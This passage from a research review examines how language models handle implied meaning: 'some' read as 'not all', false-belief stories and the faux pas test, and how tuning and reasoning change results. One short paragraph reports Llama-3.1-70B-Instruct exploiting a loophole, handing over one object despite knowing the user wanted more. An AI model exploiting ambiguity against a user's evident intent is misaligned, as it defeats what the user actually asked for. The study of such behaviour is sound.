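Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PragReST*, tried both methods on Qwen3, a stronger family of tuned models, and found little benefit. Their own method uses no human labels and no stronger model as a teacher. The model invents conversations with implied meanings, discards the ones it judges to be poor, and then explains the rest with the help of a special prompt. The prompt tells it to consider what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else. Supervised training on these explanations, with the prompt removed, teaches the model to reason this way by default. Reinforcement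 learning follows, with the model judging its own answers. In the table, PragMega is a multiple-choice test of irony, indirect requests and similar language:

| Version of Qwen3-14B | Ruis and colleagues' test | PragMega | AltPrag (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 82.7% | 81.7% | 7.78 |
| Wu and colleagues' method | 83.5% | 77.5% | 7.71 |
| Sravanthi and colleagues' method | 83.2% | 81.1% | 7.53 |
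| Park and colleagues' method with a general prompt | 84.3% | 84.6% | 8.07 |
| Park and colleagues' full method | 86.5% | 85.8% | 8.14 |

Park and colleagues had to adapt the two older methods to a reasoning model, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage. The two percentage scores are uncertain by about 1.5 and 3 points, so it isn't clear that the special prompt adds much beyond general practice. Over three training runs, the full method averaged 85.1% on Ruis and colleagues' test, just below the human average.

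The model improved without outside examples of implied meaning, which suggests that it already had most of the ability but wasn't using it reliably. Scores on general knowledge and maths stayed about the same, so the training didn't visibly reduce stored knowledge. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, reached a similar result without training. They added a summary of Grice's theory to the prompt and asked several tuned models to reason with it. On 520 questions from PragMega, accuracy rose by 3.2 to 9.6 percentage points over the better of two ordinary prompts. For larger models, just naming the theory raised accuracy by about 1 to 3 points. The summary contained no answers to the questions, so the models must already have been able to understand some implied meanings that they missed with an ordinary prompt.

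Models that match people on short exchanges can still do worse when the meaning depends on a wider context. *DRInQ* (2026) varies the context around a remark, so that a model has to use the situation to work out what the speaker means. Human annotators averaged 89%, while most of the twelve models tested scored around 60%. In one case, models took a speaker's confident manner as condescension, while people noticed that the speakers were siblings and took the remark as cooperative. Reasoning models did better than chat models from the same families, which could come from the extra reasoning or from other parts of their training. Because no base versions were tested, the results can't show whether tuning helped or hurt.

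## Reading "some" as "not all"

An indirect answer such as "I have to work" normally has one intended meaning, so a model that misses it has made a mistake. The word "some", however, allows two readings. A listener who hears that some students passed usually concludes that not all of them did, but the sentence would still be true if every student had passed. A model that reads "some" as "at least one and possibly all" is therefore logically correct. Tests of this inference measure which reading a model chooses, not whether it understands both.

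### Why "some" suggests "not all"

People who hear "some students passed" conclude that not all of them did. They assume that a cooperative speaker who knew that everyone had passed would have said so, since "all the students passed" is more informative and just as easy to say. Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature, because "some" is weaker than "all" on the same scale. Similarly, someone who says that Ann speaks French or German suggests that she doesn't speak both, although "or" logically allows it.

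A speaker can cancel this implicature like any other, as in "Some students passed; in fact, all of them did." The inference is also weaker if the speaker has seen only half of the results, since they then have no grounds for saying "all".

Some word pairs produce the inference much more reliably than others, a difference linguists call scalar diversity. Researchers measure it by asking people whether they draw the inference. In the datasets behind *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity* (2024), about 40 people answered each question, such as whether Mary thinks a problem is not unsolvable if she calls it hard. Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, sorts word pairs into five grades of strength. The top grade includes some/all, cheap/free and difficult/impossible, while the bottom grade includes small/tiny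 and ugly/hideous. A likely reason is that "all", "free" and "impossible" mark the clear end of a scale, whereas "tiny" is just further along than "small", so a speaker may call something small without meaning that it isn't tiny.

### Sixty word pairs, measured two ways

*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested whether models show the same variation, using 60 word pairs, each in 100 sentences. The direct measure compared the probabilities of "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good". The prompted measure asked the model what one can conclude from "The movie is good", offering the two possible conclusions either one at a time or together. The models were three small versions of Flan-T5 and three of Qwen2, with up to 7 billion parameters.

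The two measures correlated weakly at best, and sometimes negatively. In the most extreme case, Qwen2 rarely preferred the "not" sentence by direct probability, but almost always chose it when the prompt offered both sentences. The design may explain both results, because the "not" sentence has an extra word, which tends to lower its probability, and it was always option 1 in the prompts. In eight of nine conditions with both options, the Qwen2 models gave practically the same answers for every word pair, as a model that always answers "1" would. The prompts also offered no literal option, because someone who reads "good" literally would say that neither sentence follows.

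The study doesn't report how closely the models match human rates. It orders the pairs by how readily they trigger the inference and fits a line to each model's scores, but it doesn't specify whether the order comes from people or from the model itself. If the slopes are in percentage points per pair, several are nearly as steep as is possible with 60 pairs. That would be surprising if the order came from people. A decline was guaranteed if the pairs were ordered by the model's own scores. The study also can't show the effect of tuning, because all six models were tuned.

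### Thinking makes the reading more literal

Adults who reject "Some elephants are mammals" take longer to answer than adults who accept it, and adults reject it less often under time pressure. Some psychologists infer that reading "some" as "not all" takes effort, though others dispute this. If the same were true of language models, more thinking should produce more "not all" readings.

*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 40 open and seven closed reasoning models, keeping each model's weights fixed and changing only how much it thought before answering. In a typical item, a speaker says "Some teenagers criticize Guy", and the model must decide whether the speaker believes that not all teenagers do. Thinking made 30 of the 40 open models interpret "some", "or", or both significantly more literally. Four models became less literal.

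The table gives the change in percentage points from no thinking, or the lowest setting, to full thinking. In the first three columns, a negative number means a more literal reading. The last column is accuracy on Ruis and colleagues' test of indirect answers.

| Model | "some" | "or" | Pairs such as good/excellent | Indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | +5.5 | +6.5 |
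| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | +4.0 | +2.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8 | −24.7 | −0.3 | +3.2 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | +7.5 | +6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9 | +41.7 | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 | +20.8 | +2.5 |

Thinking doesn't make these models worse at pragmatics in general. Most of the gains in the last column are too small to be significant, but Qwen3-8B also improved by 17.5 points on a second set of indirect answers and by 10.7 on figures of speech. Most of these models shift toward literal readings only for words that have a fixed meaning in logic.

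A "yes" counts as the "not all" reading in these questions, so a model that just says "no" more often after thinking would also look more literal. This is a problem for Qwen3-8B, because when Kou and colleagues reworded the question so that "no" was the "not all" answer, thinking made that reading 22.7 points more common. In a version with three options and no "yes" or "no", the "not all" reading of "some" fell by 34 points. But the question there was whether the second sentence must be true if the first one is, and the right answer to that is "not necessarily".

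The shift is more convincing in Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b, which became more literal under both wordings. The evidence for GPT-5 is weaker because its drop with the reworded question was only 3.4 points and not significant. Much of Claude Sonnet 4.6's shift in the opposite direction came from a growing tendency to say "yes".

### Where the reading changes

To find out when a model changes its reading, Kou and colleagues cut off its written reasoning at successive points and made it answer immediately. Qwen3-8B chose "not all" for 35.8% of the "some" sentences with no reasoning, 52.0% after 128 tokens of reasoning, and 1.1% after its full reasoning. In 67.4% of traces, the model answered "not all" at one or more of the cuts but gave the literal answer at the end, a pattern Kou and colleagues call "entertain, then cancel".

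One published trace concerns whether "Some elephants are mammals" is a good way to describe the facts. The model writes that "some" means at least one, so the sentence is true. It then writes that the sentence may not be the most precise description, selects "yes", and raises the possibility that the answer is "no". The model can apply either reading, and its answer depends on which one it applies last.

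Kou and colleagues think that models turn to strict logic later in their reasoning. If every boy plays, "some boys play" is true and "not all boys play" is false, so the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. This logic is sound, but the question was about what the speaker believes. In ordinary cancellation, the hearer drops the inference because of something in the context. Here the speaker has said nothing new, and only the model's reasoning has changed.

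The traces support this explanation only partly, and the fall in "not all" readings by the end of the trace is much better established than the early rise. Words such as "technically" came before the switch in only 20.6% of the Qwen3-8B traces that changed, and they were about as common in traces that didn't change. In Qwen3-32B, "not all" readings fell without rising first. Cutting a trace short may create some of the rise. In the Qwen3.5 models, early cuts also increased the stronger reading of pairs such as good/excellent, even though the log odds at the answer still favoured the literal reading.

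### Is the inference available but unused?

A model that answers literally but can still reach "not all" has undergone another change of expression. The best evidence for such a change comes from an experiment in which Kou and colleagues opened the model's reasoning with one fixed sentence about what the speaker intends to convey. Qwen3.5-9B then chose "not all" for 44.9% of the "some" sentences, compared with 1.3% after ordinary thinking and 39.7% without thinking. The rate was 11.5% with a neutral opening sentence of the same length and 5.1% with one about strict logic. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B, whose rate rose from 0% to 12.8% but remained below the 29.5% it had scored without thinking.

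A model can produce "not all" without inferring it from what the speaker knows. Kou and colleagues also wrote scenarios in which the speaker had checked either every object or only some of them. People should draw the inference only when the speaker has checked everything, and a panel of annotators did so in all 24 scenarios they judged. With thinking, Qwen3-32B drew it only 4.2 percentage points more often when the speaker had checked everything than when the speaker had not. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap was 84.0 points at low effort and 62.5 at high effort. So gpt-oss-120b seems able to take the speaker's knowledge into account, but seems to do so less when it thinks for longer. In most of the other models, "not all" may be closer to a habitual association with "some" than to an inference about the speaker.

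Results from real conversations raise the same doubt. For *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) took 46 remarks containing "some" from recorded telephone calls and wrote a follow-up to each that cancels the "not all" inference. For example, a remark that some places "nail them for tax" is followed by "I think they all do that now". Before seeing the follow-up, Qwen3-14B accepted the "not all" interpretation for 89.1% of the remarks when it answered without thinking, and for 58.7% when allowed up to 512 tokens of thinking. GPT-5.4's acceptance rate fell less, from 89.1% to 82.6%. Thinking improved the response to cancellation, with Qwen3-14B lowering its probability for "not all" after 97.8% of the follow-ups, compared with 67.4% without thinking.

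Neither half of this result proves much about implicature. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B accepted "not all" for every item even when the researchers left out the remark, so the interpretations were evidently plausible without it. The example follow-up contradicts "not all", so even a reader who had never drawn the inference would rate "not all" as less likely after learning that all places do it.

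Cho tried to find the inference in the internal states of four open models. The study takes the state $h$ for a sentence such as "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun" and shifts it:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The direction $v$ runs from the states for "all" sentences to the states for "not all" sentences, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. Few "some" sentences were closer to their "not all" version than to their "all" version before the shift, but most were afterwards. This is almost guaranteed, because $v$ points from one to the other. Cho also found that the models' original differences between word pairs survived better when $\alpha$ varied with the strength grades, and concluded that the models encode scalar diversity. But that variation came from the grades, not from the models. The shifted states were never fed back into the models to produce an answer, so the experiment can't show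 whether a model has an inference it fails to use.

A related inference shows more clearly that a model can respond literally even when it knows what the speaker meant. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible while complying with a user who asked for "some" of them. When asked what the user wanted, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct always answered more than one, yet it handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. However, the inference here is "more than one" rather than "not all", and the instructions gave the model a reason to hand over as few objects as possible.

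### Base models and their tuned versions

Kou and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. Every model received the same prompt with four examples and answered without thinking. The percentages are "not all" readings for "some", "not both" readings for "or", and accuracy on indirect answers:

| Model and stage | "some" | "or" | Indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, base | 75.6 | 74.7 | 67.0 |
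| after SFT on written reasoning | 39.7 | 50.5 | 76.8 |
| after DPO | 53.8 | 48.5 | 75.1 |
| after reinforcement learning | 32.1 | 42.4 | 74.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 43.6 | 31.3 | 69.8 |
| after SFT | 42.3 | 31.3 | 73.3 |
| after DPO | 37.2 | 19.2 | 70.5 |
| after reinforcement learning | 24.4 | 16.2 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 41.0 | 7.1 | 66.7 |
| after SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 85.9 | 65.7 | 73.7 |

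Both OLMo models became more literal over post-training as a whole, while their accuracy on indirect answers rose at least slightly. In Tülu 3, another open model, the "not all" reading fell from 46.2% to 14.1% with DPO. But no single stage caused the shift in every model, and Qwen2.5 became much less literal. Kou and colleagues had predicted that reinforcement learning would cause the shift, but when they tested versions of OLMo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, "not all" readings had stayed about the same or increased.

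I would treat these figures as preliminary. Each rests on only 26 to 33 sentences for "some" or "or", and the researchers don't report results for the reworded question on these checkpoints, so part of the change could be a weaker tendency to say "yes". The pattern fits with Yu and colleagues' finding that tuned models explain speakers' choices better than base models do. The tuned models' explanations did better mainly because they more accurately identified what the speaker was trying to achieve. Tuning can improve that skill while also making a model more likely to read "some" as compatible with "all".

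### A claimed decline in newer models

A short 2025 abstract, *Gricean Maxims in LLM Development*, claims that pragmatic competence is declining across model generations. It measured how much less often people and models called statements false when they switched from a pragmatic to a literal interpretation. The drop was about 7% for people, 3% for GPT-3.5, 1.5% for GPT-4o, 1% for Claude Opus 4 and zero for GPT-4.1. The abstract concludes that GPT-3.5 is the most competent of the four models.

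The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The abstract calls the test preliminary and doesn't give the number of items. If there were 100, a 3% drop would be three answers. In the second experiment, which made the stronger word relevant to the conversation, GPT-4.1 showed by far the largest change, 24.6% compared with about 3% for GPT-3.5. However, the discussion attributes that success to GPT-4o and dismisses it as pattern matching. Even a real difference between these models would not isolate the effect of tuning.

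## Tracking what a character falsely believes

Someone who hears "some" should consider what the speaker knows before inferring "not all". The false belief task tests reasoning about what others know more directly. It presents a story in which a character misses a change and still believes something that is no longer true, and the reader has to predict what the character will think or do. Psychologists treat the task as a test of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others and use them to predict behaviour.

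In an early version of the false-belief test, a boy puts chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) recount in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* that when children were asked where the boy would look, none of those aged three to four pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

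### One story in four versions

Three studies from 2026 gave language models the same 192 short passages, which Sean Trott and others had written for a 2023 experiment. In one passage, David and Marta buy wine for a party. David puts it in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta decides the wine should be cold and moves it to the fridge. David comes home and wants to put out the wine. In the true-belief version, David watches Marta move the wine before he leaves.

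The last sentence is unfinished. It either mentions David's belief ("David thinks the wine is in the") or describes an action ("David goes to get the wine from the"). The researchers compute the log odds of "garage" against "fridge" as the next word. A positive number counts as the answer "garage" and a negative one as "fridge". Here are invented log odds for all four versions:

| What David saw | Ending | Correct answer | Log odds | Model's answer |
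|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the move | "thinks" | Garage | 2.5 | Garage |
| Watched the move | "thinks" | Fridge | 0.5 | Garage |
| Missed the move | "goes to get" | Garage | 0.5 | Garage |
| Watched the move | "goes to get" | Fridge | −1.5 | Fridge |

This model is sensitive to what David knows, because the log odds rise by 2 when he misses the move, with either ending. But "thinks" also raises the log odds by 2, whatever David saw, and this causes the one mistake. Sensitivity therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy. If every number in the table were 3 higher, the model would be just as sensitive but would always answer "garage" and get only half the versions right.

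A model that answered "garage" after "thinks" and "fridge" otherwise would also score 50%. Each of the 12 scenarios has 16 versions, because the passages also vary which place they mention first and which last. A model therefore can't improve its score by repeating the place mentioned last.

### Does tuning reward perspective-taking?

van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, suggested why tuning might improve performance on such tests. Human communication depends on a willingness to take the other person's perspective, and children grow up being rewarded for communicating cooperatively. Instruction tuning similarly rewards responses that suit the user and the context. It might therefore strengthen a model's ability to take someone else's perspective, which the false belief task also requires.

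They proposed this to explain their own results. They tested four base models, seven tuned models and 73 children aged seven to ten on false beliefs, non-literal language and nested mental states, such as what Helen thought Sam believed. Averaged over the tests, no base model reached the children's level. Only large tuned models came close or did better, with GPT-4 well ahead.

However, the comparison is weak evidence about tuning. GPT-4 and the other strongest models had no base version in the study, and the tuned models answered questions while the base models completed sentences. Three of the four base models beat the children on the simplest false belief stories, but the children averaged only 0.45 out of 1 on these, partly because they had to read from a screen and type explanations. A tuned version of GPT-3 did unusually badly on the same stories, probably because of the question format.

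### Forty-one models and no clear benefit

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* makes a much larger comparison, of 41 models. Fourteen were sensitive to what the character knew, after a correction for testing so many models. Average accuracy was 56.4%. The best models, versions of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for 613 people who had each read one passage.

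The researchers then tried to predict each model's average accuracy from its size, the amount of text it had trained on and whether it was tuned. Only size had a significant effect. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The base version of OLMo 2 13B was among the top performers, as were its tuned versions. In another test, of seven larger models, the lowest score (57.8%) and the highest (73.4%) both came from tuned models.

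The researchers reran the 21 tuned models using each model's own chat template. They asked a question, such as where David thinks the wine is, and compared the two places as endings to a partly written answer. Average accuracy was 62%, compared with 59.4% with plain text. The difference was statistically significant, but the best models didn't improve, so an unfamiliar format explains little of the gap between models and people.

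These averages imply that the 20 base models scored about 53% with plain text, roughly six points below the tuned ones. That difference should not all be attributed to tuning, because the base group includes the Pythia models, which have no tuned counterparts in the study and were trained on far less text than OLMo 2.

### Why "thinks" suggests a mistake

Someone who says "David knows the wine is in the fridge" takes it for granted that the wine is there. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) groups "thinks" with verbs such as "hope" and "suspect", which leave open whether what follows is true. But a speaker who was sure about the wine would usually say "knows", so "David thinks the wine is in the fridge" weakly suggests that it isn't there. Linguists call this an anti-presupposition. It resembles the inference from "some" to "not all", because choosing a weaker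 word suggests that the stronger one doesn't apply.

If the sentence stops before naming the place, the same expectation favours a place where the wine is *not*, which is the garage in every version of the story. This leads to the right answer if David missed the move and the wrong one if he watched it.

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, people also chose the original place more often after "thinks", and the size of this effect was almost exactly in the middle of the range for the 41 models. But what the character had seen affected people more than it affected any model. The researchers suggest that a model can learn the first effect from how people use the word "thinks", whereas the second may require keeping track of the situation and of who knows what.

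Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured both effects in 17 open models. The table below shows the percentage of stories for which each OLMo 2 model, at the end of the main pretraining stage, chose the original place (the garage, in David's case). Each percentage is converted from the accuracy they measured on 48 stories.

| Size of OLMo 2 | "thinks", missed the move | "thinks", watched it | "goes to get", missed the move | "goes to get", watched it |
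|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29 | 25 | 25 | 23 |
| 7 billion | 56 | 31 | 4 | 0 |
| 13 billion | 94 | 81 | 54 | 10 |
| 32 billion | 98 | 65 | 83 | 25 |
| Perfect score | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The 13-billion-parameter model answers 94% of false belief stories correctly when they end in "thinks", but it also wrongly gives the original place for 81% of the stories in which the character watched the move. What the character saw therefore changes its answers by only 13 points. With "goes to get", the difference is 44 points, even though the model gets just 54% of the false belief stories right. A benchmark made up only of false belief stories ending in "thinks" would badly overstate this model's ability.

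### From pretraining to tuning

The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 exceeded 80% on a grammar benchmark within 25 billion training tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the false belief task.

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, found that neither model size nor the amount of training text was enough alone for a model to track false beliefs. Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters stayed at chance after about 300 billion tokens, as did the smallest OLMo 2 model after 4 trillion tokens. Only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models improved, late in pretraining.

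In the 13-billion-parameter model, the effect of "thinks" also appeared late and fairly suddenly. Accuracy dropped on true-belief stories ending in "thinks" as it rose on false-belief stories ending in an action. In both cases the model chose the original place more often, so some of the apparent progress on false beliefs could be a general shift towards that answer.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched OLMo 2's published training data and found no sign of the test passages, so the model had not simply memorized them. However, the training text probably contains many similar stories in which the character who leaves the room is mistaken. The researchers suggest that models learn this standard plot along with the usual uses of "thinks", and that the combination can outweigh the details of a particular story. Pretraining a model without any such stories would test this explanation.

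The bias remained after tuning. Rivière and colleagues followed the 13-billion-parameter model through instruction tuning and preference training, and found that its accuracy barely changed for stories ending in "thinks". It improved markedly for false belief stories ending in an action, where the last sentence contains no cue that David's belief matters.

A stronger habit of answering "garage" could also produce this gain, but it would lower accuracy on true-belief stories, in which David watched the move. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that post-training had little effect on OLMo 2's accuracy on those stories, apart from drops in the 32-billion-parameter model and, for stories ending in an action, in the smallest model. The 13-billion-parameter model therefore seems to take David's absence into account more often after tuning. This is the best evidence here for van Duijn and colleagues'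 hypothesis, although it comes from one model and a small set of stories.

### Adding and subtracting "thinks"

To test whether the wording itself drives the answers, Kouwenhoven and colleagues changed the internal states of the tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They took pairs of stories that differed only in their endings, averaged the differences between the model's last-token states, and added this "think" vector to, or subtracted it from, the model's state for a new story. For each scenario, they computed the vector from the other 11 scenarios, so it could not contain details of the story under test.

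The vector worked best in layers 10 to 12. Adding it to stories that ended in an action made the model more accurate when the character had missed the move and less accurate when the character had watched. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. For stories that already ended in "thinks", subtracting the vector raised accuracy on true-belief stories and lowered it on false-belief stories. The only surprise was that adding the vector to false-belief stories ending in "thinks" also lowered accuracy, perhaps because it made an already strong signal too strong.

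These results show that the difference in wording can change the answer while the events of the story stay the same. Subtracting the vector improves answers for one kind of story but worsens them for the other, so the results don't show that it improves the model's grasp of beliefs. In the invented example, subtracting 2 from both "thinks" scores would make all four answers correct, but subtracting 3 would make the model wrong about the David who missed the move. Comparing true- and false-belief stories while subtracting the vector at several strengths would show whether the model becomes more sensitive to what David saw or just changes its preferred answer.

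The vector also captures more than the verb, because one ending describes a belief and the other an action, and the two endings use different prepositions. Comparing "thinks" with "knows" would better isolate the suggestion of doubt.

### Why the studies disagree about tuning

The 41-model study found no significant effect of tuning, while Kouwenhoven and colleagues report gains for both instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Both studies used the same stories, so the different results must come from the models and the statistics.

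The first analysis reduces each model to a single average over all four kinds of story, so a gain on false beliefs can cancel out a loss on true ones. An improvement of a few points is also hard to detect with only 41 models from very different families. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that tuning has no effect.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues analysed every answer separately, allowed for differences between model families, and let the effect of tuning depend on the type of story. This makes small effects much easier to detect. It may also make the results look more certain than they are, because a model's answers to 16 versions of one scenario aren't independent, and the analysis doesn't adjust for individual models or scenarios.

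Their figures for the gains are also easy to misread. Instruction tuning raised the log odds of a correct answer by 0.33 and reasoning training by 0.74, which they describe as overall improvements. But their regression includes interactions. Under the usual default coding, these two numbers would apply only to false belief stories ending in "thinks", and the pattern of the other estimates fits that reading. The effects on other stories then come from adding the interaction terms:

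| Type of story | Instruction tuning | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, "thinks" | +0.33 | +0.74 |
| False belief, action | +0.33 + 0.37 = +0.70 | +0.74 − 1.09 = −0.35 |

A base model that was right half the time on false-belief stories ending in an action would be right about 67% of the time after instruction tuning and 41% after reasoning training. Reasoning training also made the models relatively worse at true-belief stories (by 0.93). If this interpretation is correct, the studies' results are mostly consistent. Instruction tuning helps most with the stories on which Rivière and colleagues saw OLMo 2 improve, and an average over all four types hides much of the benefit. Instruction tuning also reduces the effect of "thinks", because it helps more when the word is absent. Reasoning training increases that effect and does not help in general.

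The result for reasoning training is limited because it comes from only a few models in the Qwen 3 and OLMo 3 families, which had to complete the sentence immediately, without the chain of thought they were trained to write. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) let reasoning models think first. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini and a version of Claude all answered the simplest false belief stories correctly. Claude also did so without thinking, so those stories were too easy to show any benefit from thinking.

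On 14 questions about altered stories, Claude earned 71% of the points with thinking and 50% without. De Haan and colleagues conclude that thinking makes a model more reliable at finding an answer it could already reach, rather than giving it a new kind of social reasoning. Even with thinking, Claude still gave some habitual answers. In one altered story, Lin moves a flower from the top of a chest to a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude called it a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The researchers marked this wrong because someone who pictured the room would notice a difference from the usual story, presumably that the flower was in plain view.

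### Is the test about beliefs at all?

A model that answers correctly about David may still not consistently track who knows what. Rivière and colleagues asked the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 about Marta, who moved the wine herself and always knows where it is. After "Marta thinks", the model still favoured the garage. The word "thinks" multiplied the odds of the garage by roughly nine. David's absence during the move multiplied them by about two and a half, as though his mistaken belief had carried over to her.

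The model could usually report where the wine had started, where it ended up and who had moved it. But when asked who had put it in its original place, it tended to name Marta instead of David. These checks used the model before tuning, so they can't show whether tuning makes its picture of the story more consistent.

Simpler examples show that base models can keep beliefs and facts apart. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) used prompts stating that Anna believes a cup is blue although it is really red. When the prompt also included worked examples, base models from three families correctly gave the believed colour in 90–98% of cases and the real colour in 97–100%.

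The researchers traced this to two parts of the models' internal states. One holds the colour and works the same way for beliefs and facts. The other, at the end of the query, determines whether the model reports the belief or the fact. They could make a model switch between the cup's real colour and the one Anna believed, in every test item, by changing only the second part. For harder questions, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks, instruction tuning sharply improved accuracy when the prompt had no examples. But a more helpful prompt also improved the base models' answers, so some of that gain came from better access to an ability they already had.

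The mechanism may not be specific to beliefs. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compared three kinds of outdated information. In the first task, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and the owner moves it after she leaves. In the second, someone photographs the truck before it moves, so the photograph still shows the old street. In the third, a Python program copies a list and then changes the original, so the copy keeps the old values. Each task also had a version in which the information stayed up to date.

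In the tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, much the same attention heads responded in the belief, photograph and Python code tasks when the stored information no longer matched the current state. A later group of heads then retrieved the answer. The researchers altered the first group during the belief stories, using the average difference between the outdated and up-to-date versions of each task. The difference from the belief stories moved the answers by 20.9 logits, the one from photographs by 23.2 and the one from Python code by 15.6. Differences taken from other tasks had a weaker effect on the photograph and code tasks, between 23% and 68% of the effect of each task's own difference.

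This is strong evidence that the model doesn't need a mechanism used only for reasoning about other minds to solve these stories. A model using a shared mechanism can still be reasoning about beliefs, because understanding David's mistake involves noticing that his information is out of date. Sahin and colleagues don't rule out additional circuits specific to beliefs, and they tested only two tuned models on a few simple story templates. In people, one brain region responds more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, which researchers usually interpret as a sign of specialized machinery.

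The finding matters for van Duijn and colleagues' hypothesis because tuning could raise scores on false belief stories just by improving how a model tracks outdated information of any kind. Sahin and colleagues didn't compare base and tuned versions, so they can't say whether the shared heads come from pretraining or whether tuning sharpens them. A direct test would give both versions of a model the belief stories and matching photograph stories. If tuning improved scores on both equally, cooperative communication wouldn't be needed to explain the gain. A larger gain on the belief stories would be much better evidence that tuning teaches models to take another person's perspective.

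## GPT-4 and the faux pas test

Stories like the one about David and the wine give a model two places to choose between, but a model that writes its own answer can also reply that the answer isn't clear from the story. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 often did this on the faux pas test, although it matched or beat people on four other tests of social reasoning. They concluded that GPT-4 could infer the right answer but wouldn't commit to it.

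### What Lisa knew

A faux pas is a remark that hurts or offends someone because the speaker doesn't know or has forgotten something. In one of the test stories, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. Four questions follow: whether anyone said something they shouldn't have, what it was, a factual question about the story, and whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. Strachan and colleagues scored only the answer to the last question, which should always be no.

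They gave ten published stories and five new ones to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, with 15 sessions for each model. The study had 1,907 human participants in all. Of these, 250 took the five main tests, about 50 per test. The table shows how the models did compared with them:

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Same (near perfect) | Same | Same |
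| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hints | Better | About the same | Worse |
| Stories about lies and misunderstandings | Better | About the same | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Much worse | Better |

In *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026) reported faux pas test scores of about 60% for GPT-4 and 90% for people. GPT-3.5 got almost every story wrong, while Llama 2 had a perfect score in 14 of its 15 sessions.

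Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that the study is commonly criticized because GPT-4 had probably seen the published tests in training. This casts more doubt on its high scores than on its low one. GPT-4 did about as well on the new stories as on the published ones, but the new stories follow the same pattern, so they are only a partial check.

Both GPT models correctly answered that Jill would feel hurt. They failed the last question, about what the speaker knew, because they usually replied that the story didn't give enough information. They answered that the speaker knew in only two of 349 responses.

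That reply is literally correct, since the story never mentions what Lisa knew. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) illustrates the test with another story, in which a guest tells his hosts that he likes cakes except for apple pie, without realizing that they have made him one. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* (2024), one referee shared GPT-4's view of this story, since the guest might have known about the pie and assumed that his hosts had forgotten his tastes. About 78% of people gave the expected answer for the pie story and 92% for the curtains story. GPT-4's answer is therefore defensible but unusual, much like reading "some" as "possibly all".

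### Asking which is more likely

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what the speaker knew. It might identify the right answer as a possibility but be unable to rank it above the alternatives. Or it might rank the right answer highest and still avoid committing to it.

To find out, the researchers changed the last question to whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. A model that had failed only because it wouldn't commit to an answer should now answer correctly, and GPT-4 did so every time. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, but it failed to recognize the faux pas in about 9% of cases.

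However, the right answer was still the same for every story, so a model with a habit of answering "didn't know" would also get a perfect score. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories with three versions each. In one, Michael was an awkward boy who wrote poetry at school. Years later, at a reunion, he meets Amanda, who was in his English class. Amanda does one of three things:

- She complains about an awkward boy who wrote poetry and hopes he isn't there, which suggests that she doesn't recognize Michael.
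- She asks where the bar is, which suggests nothing either way.
- She asks Michael whether he still writes poetry, which suggests that she does recognize him.

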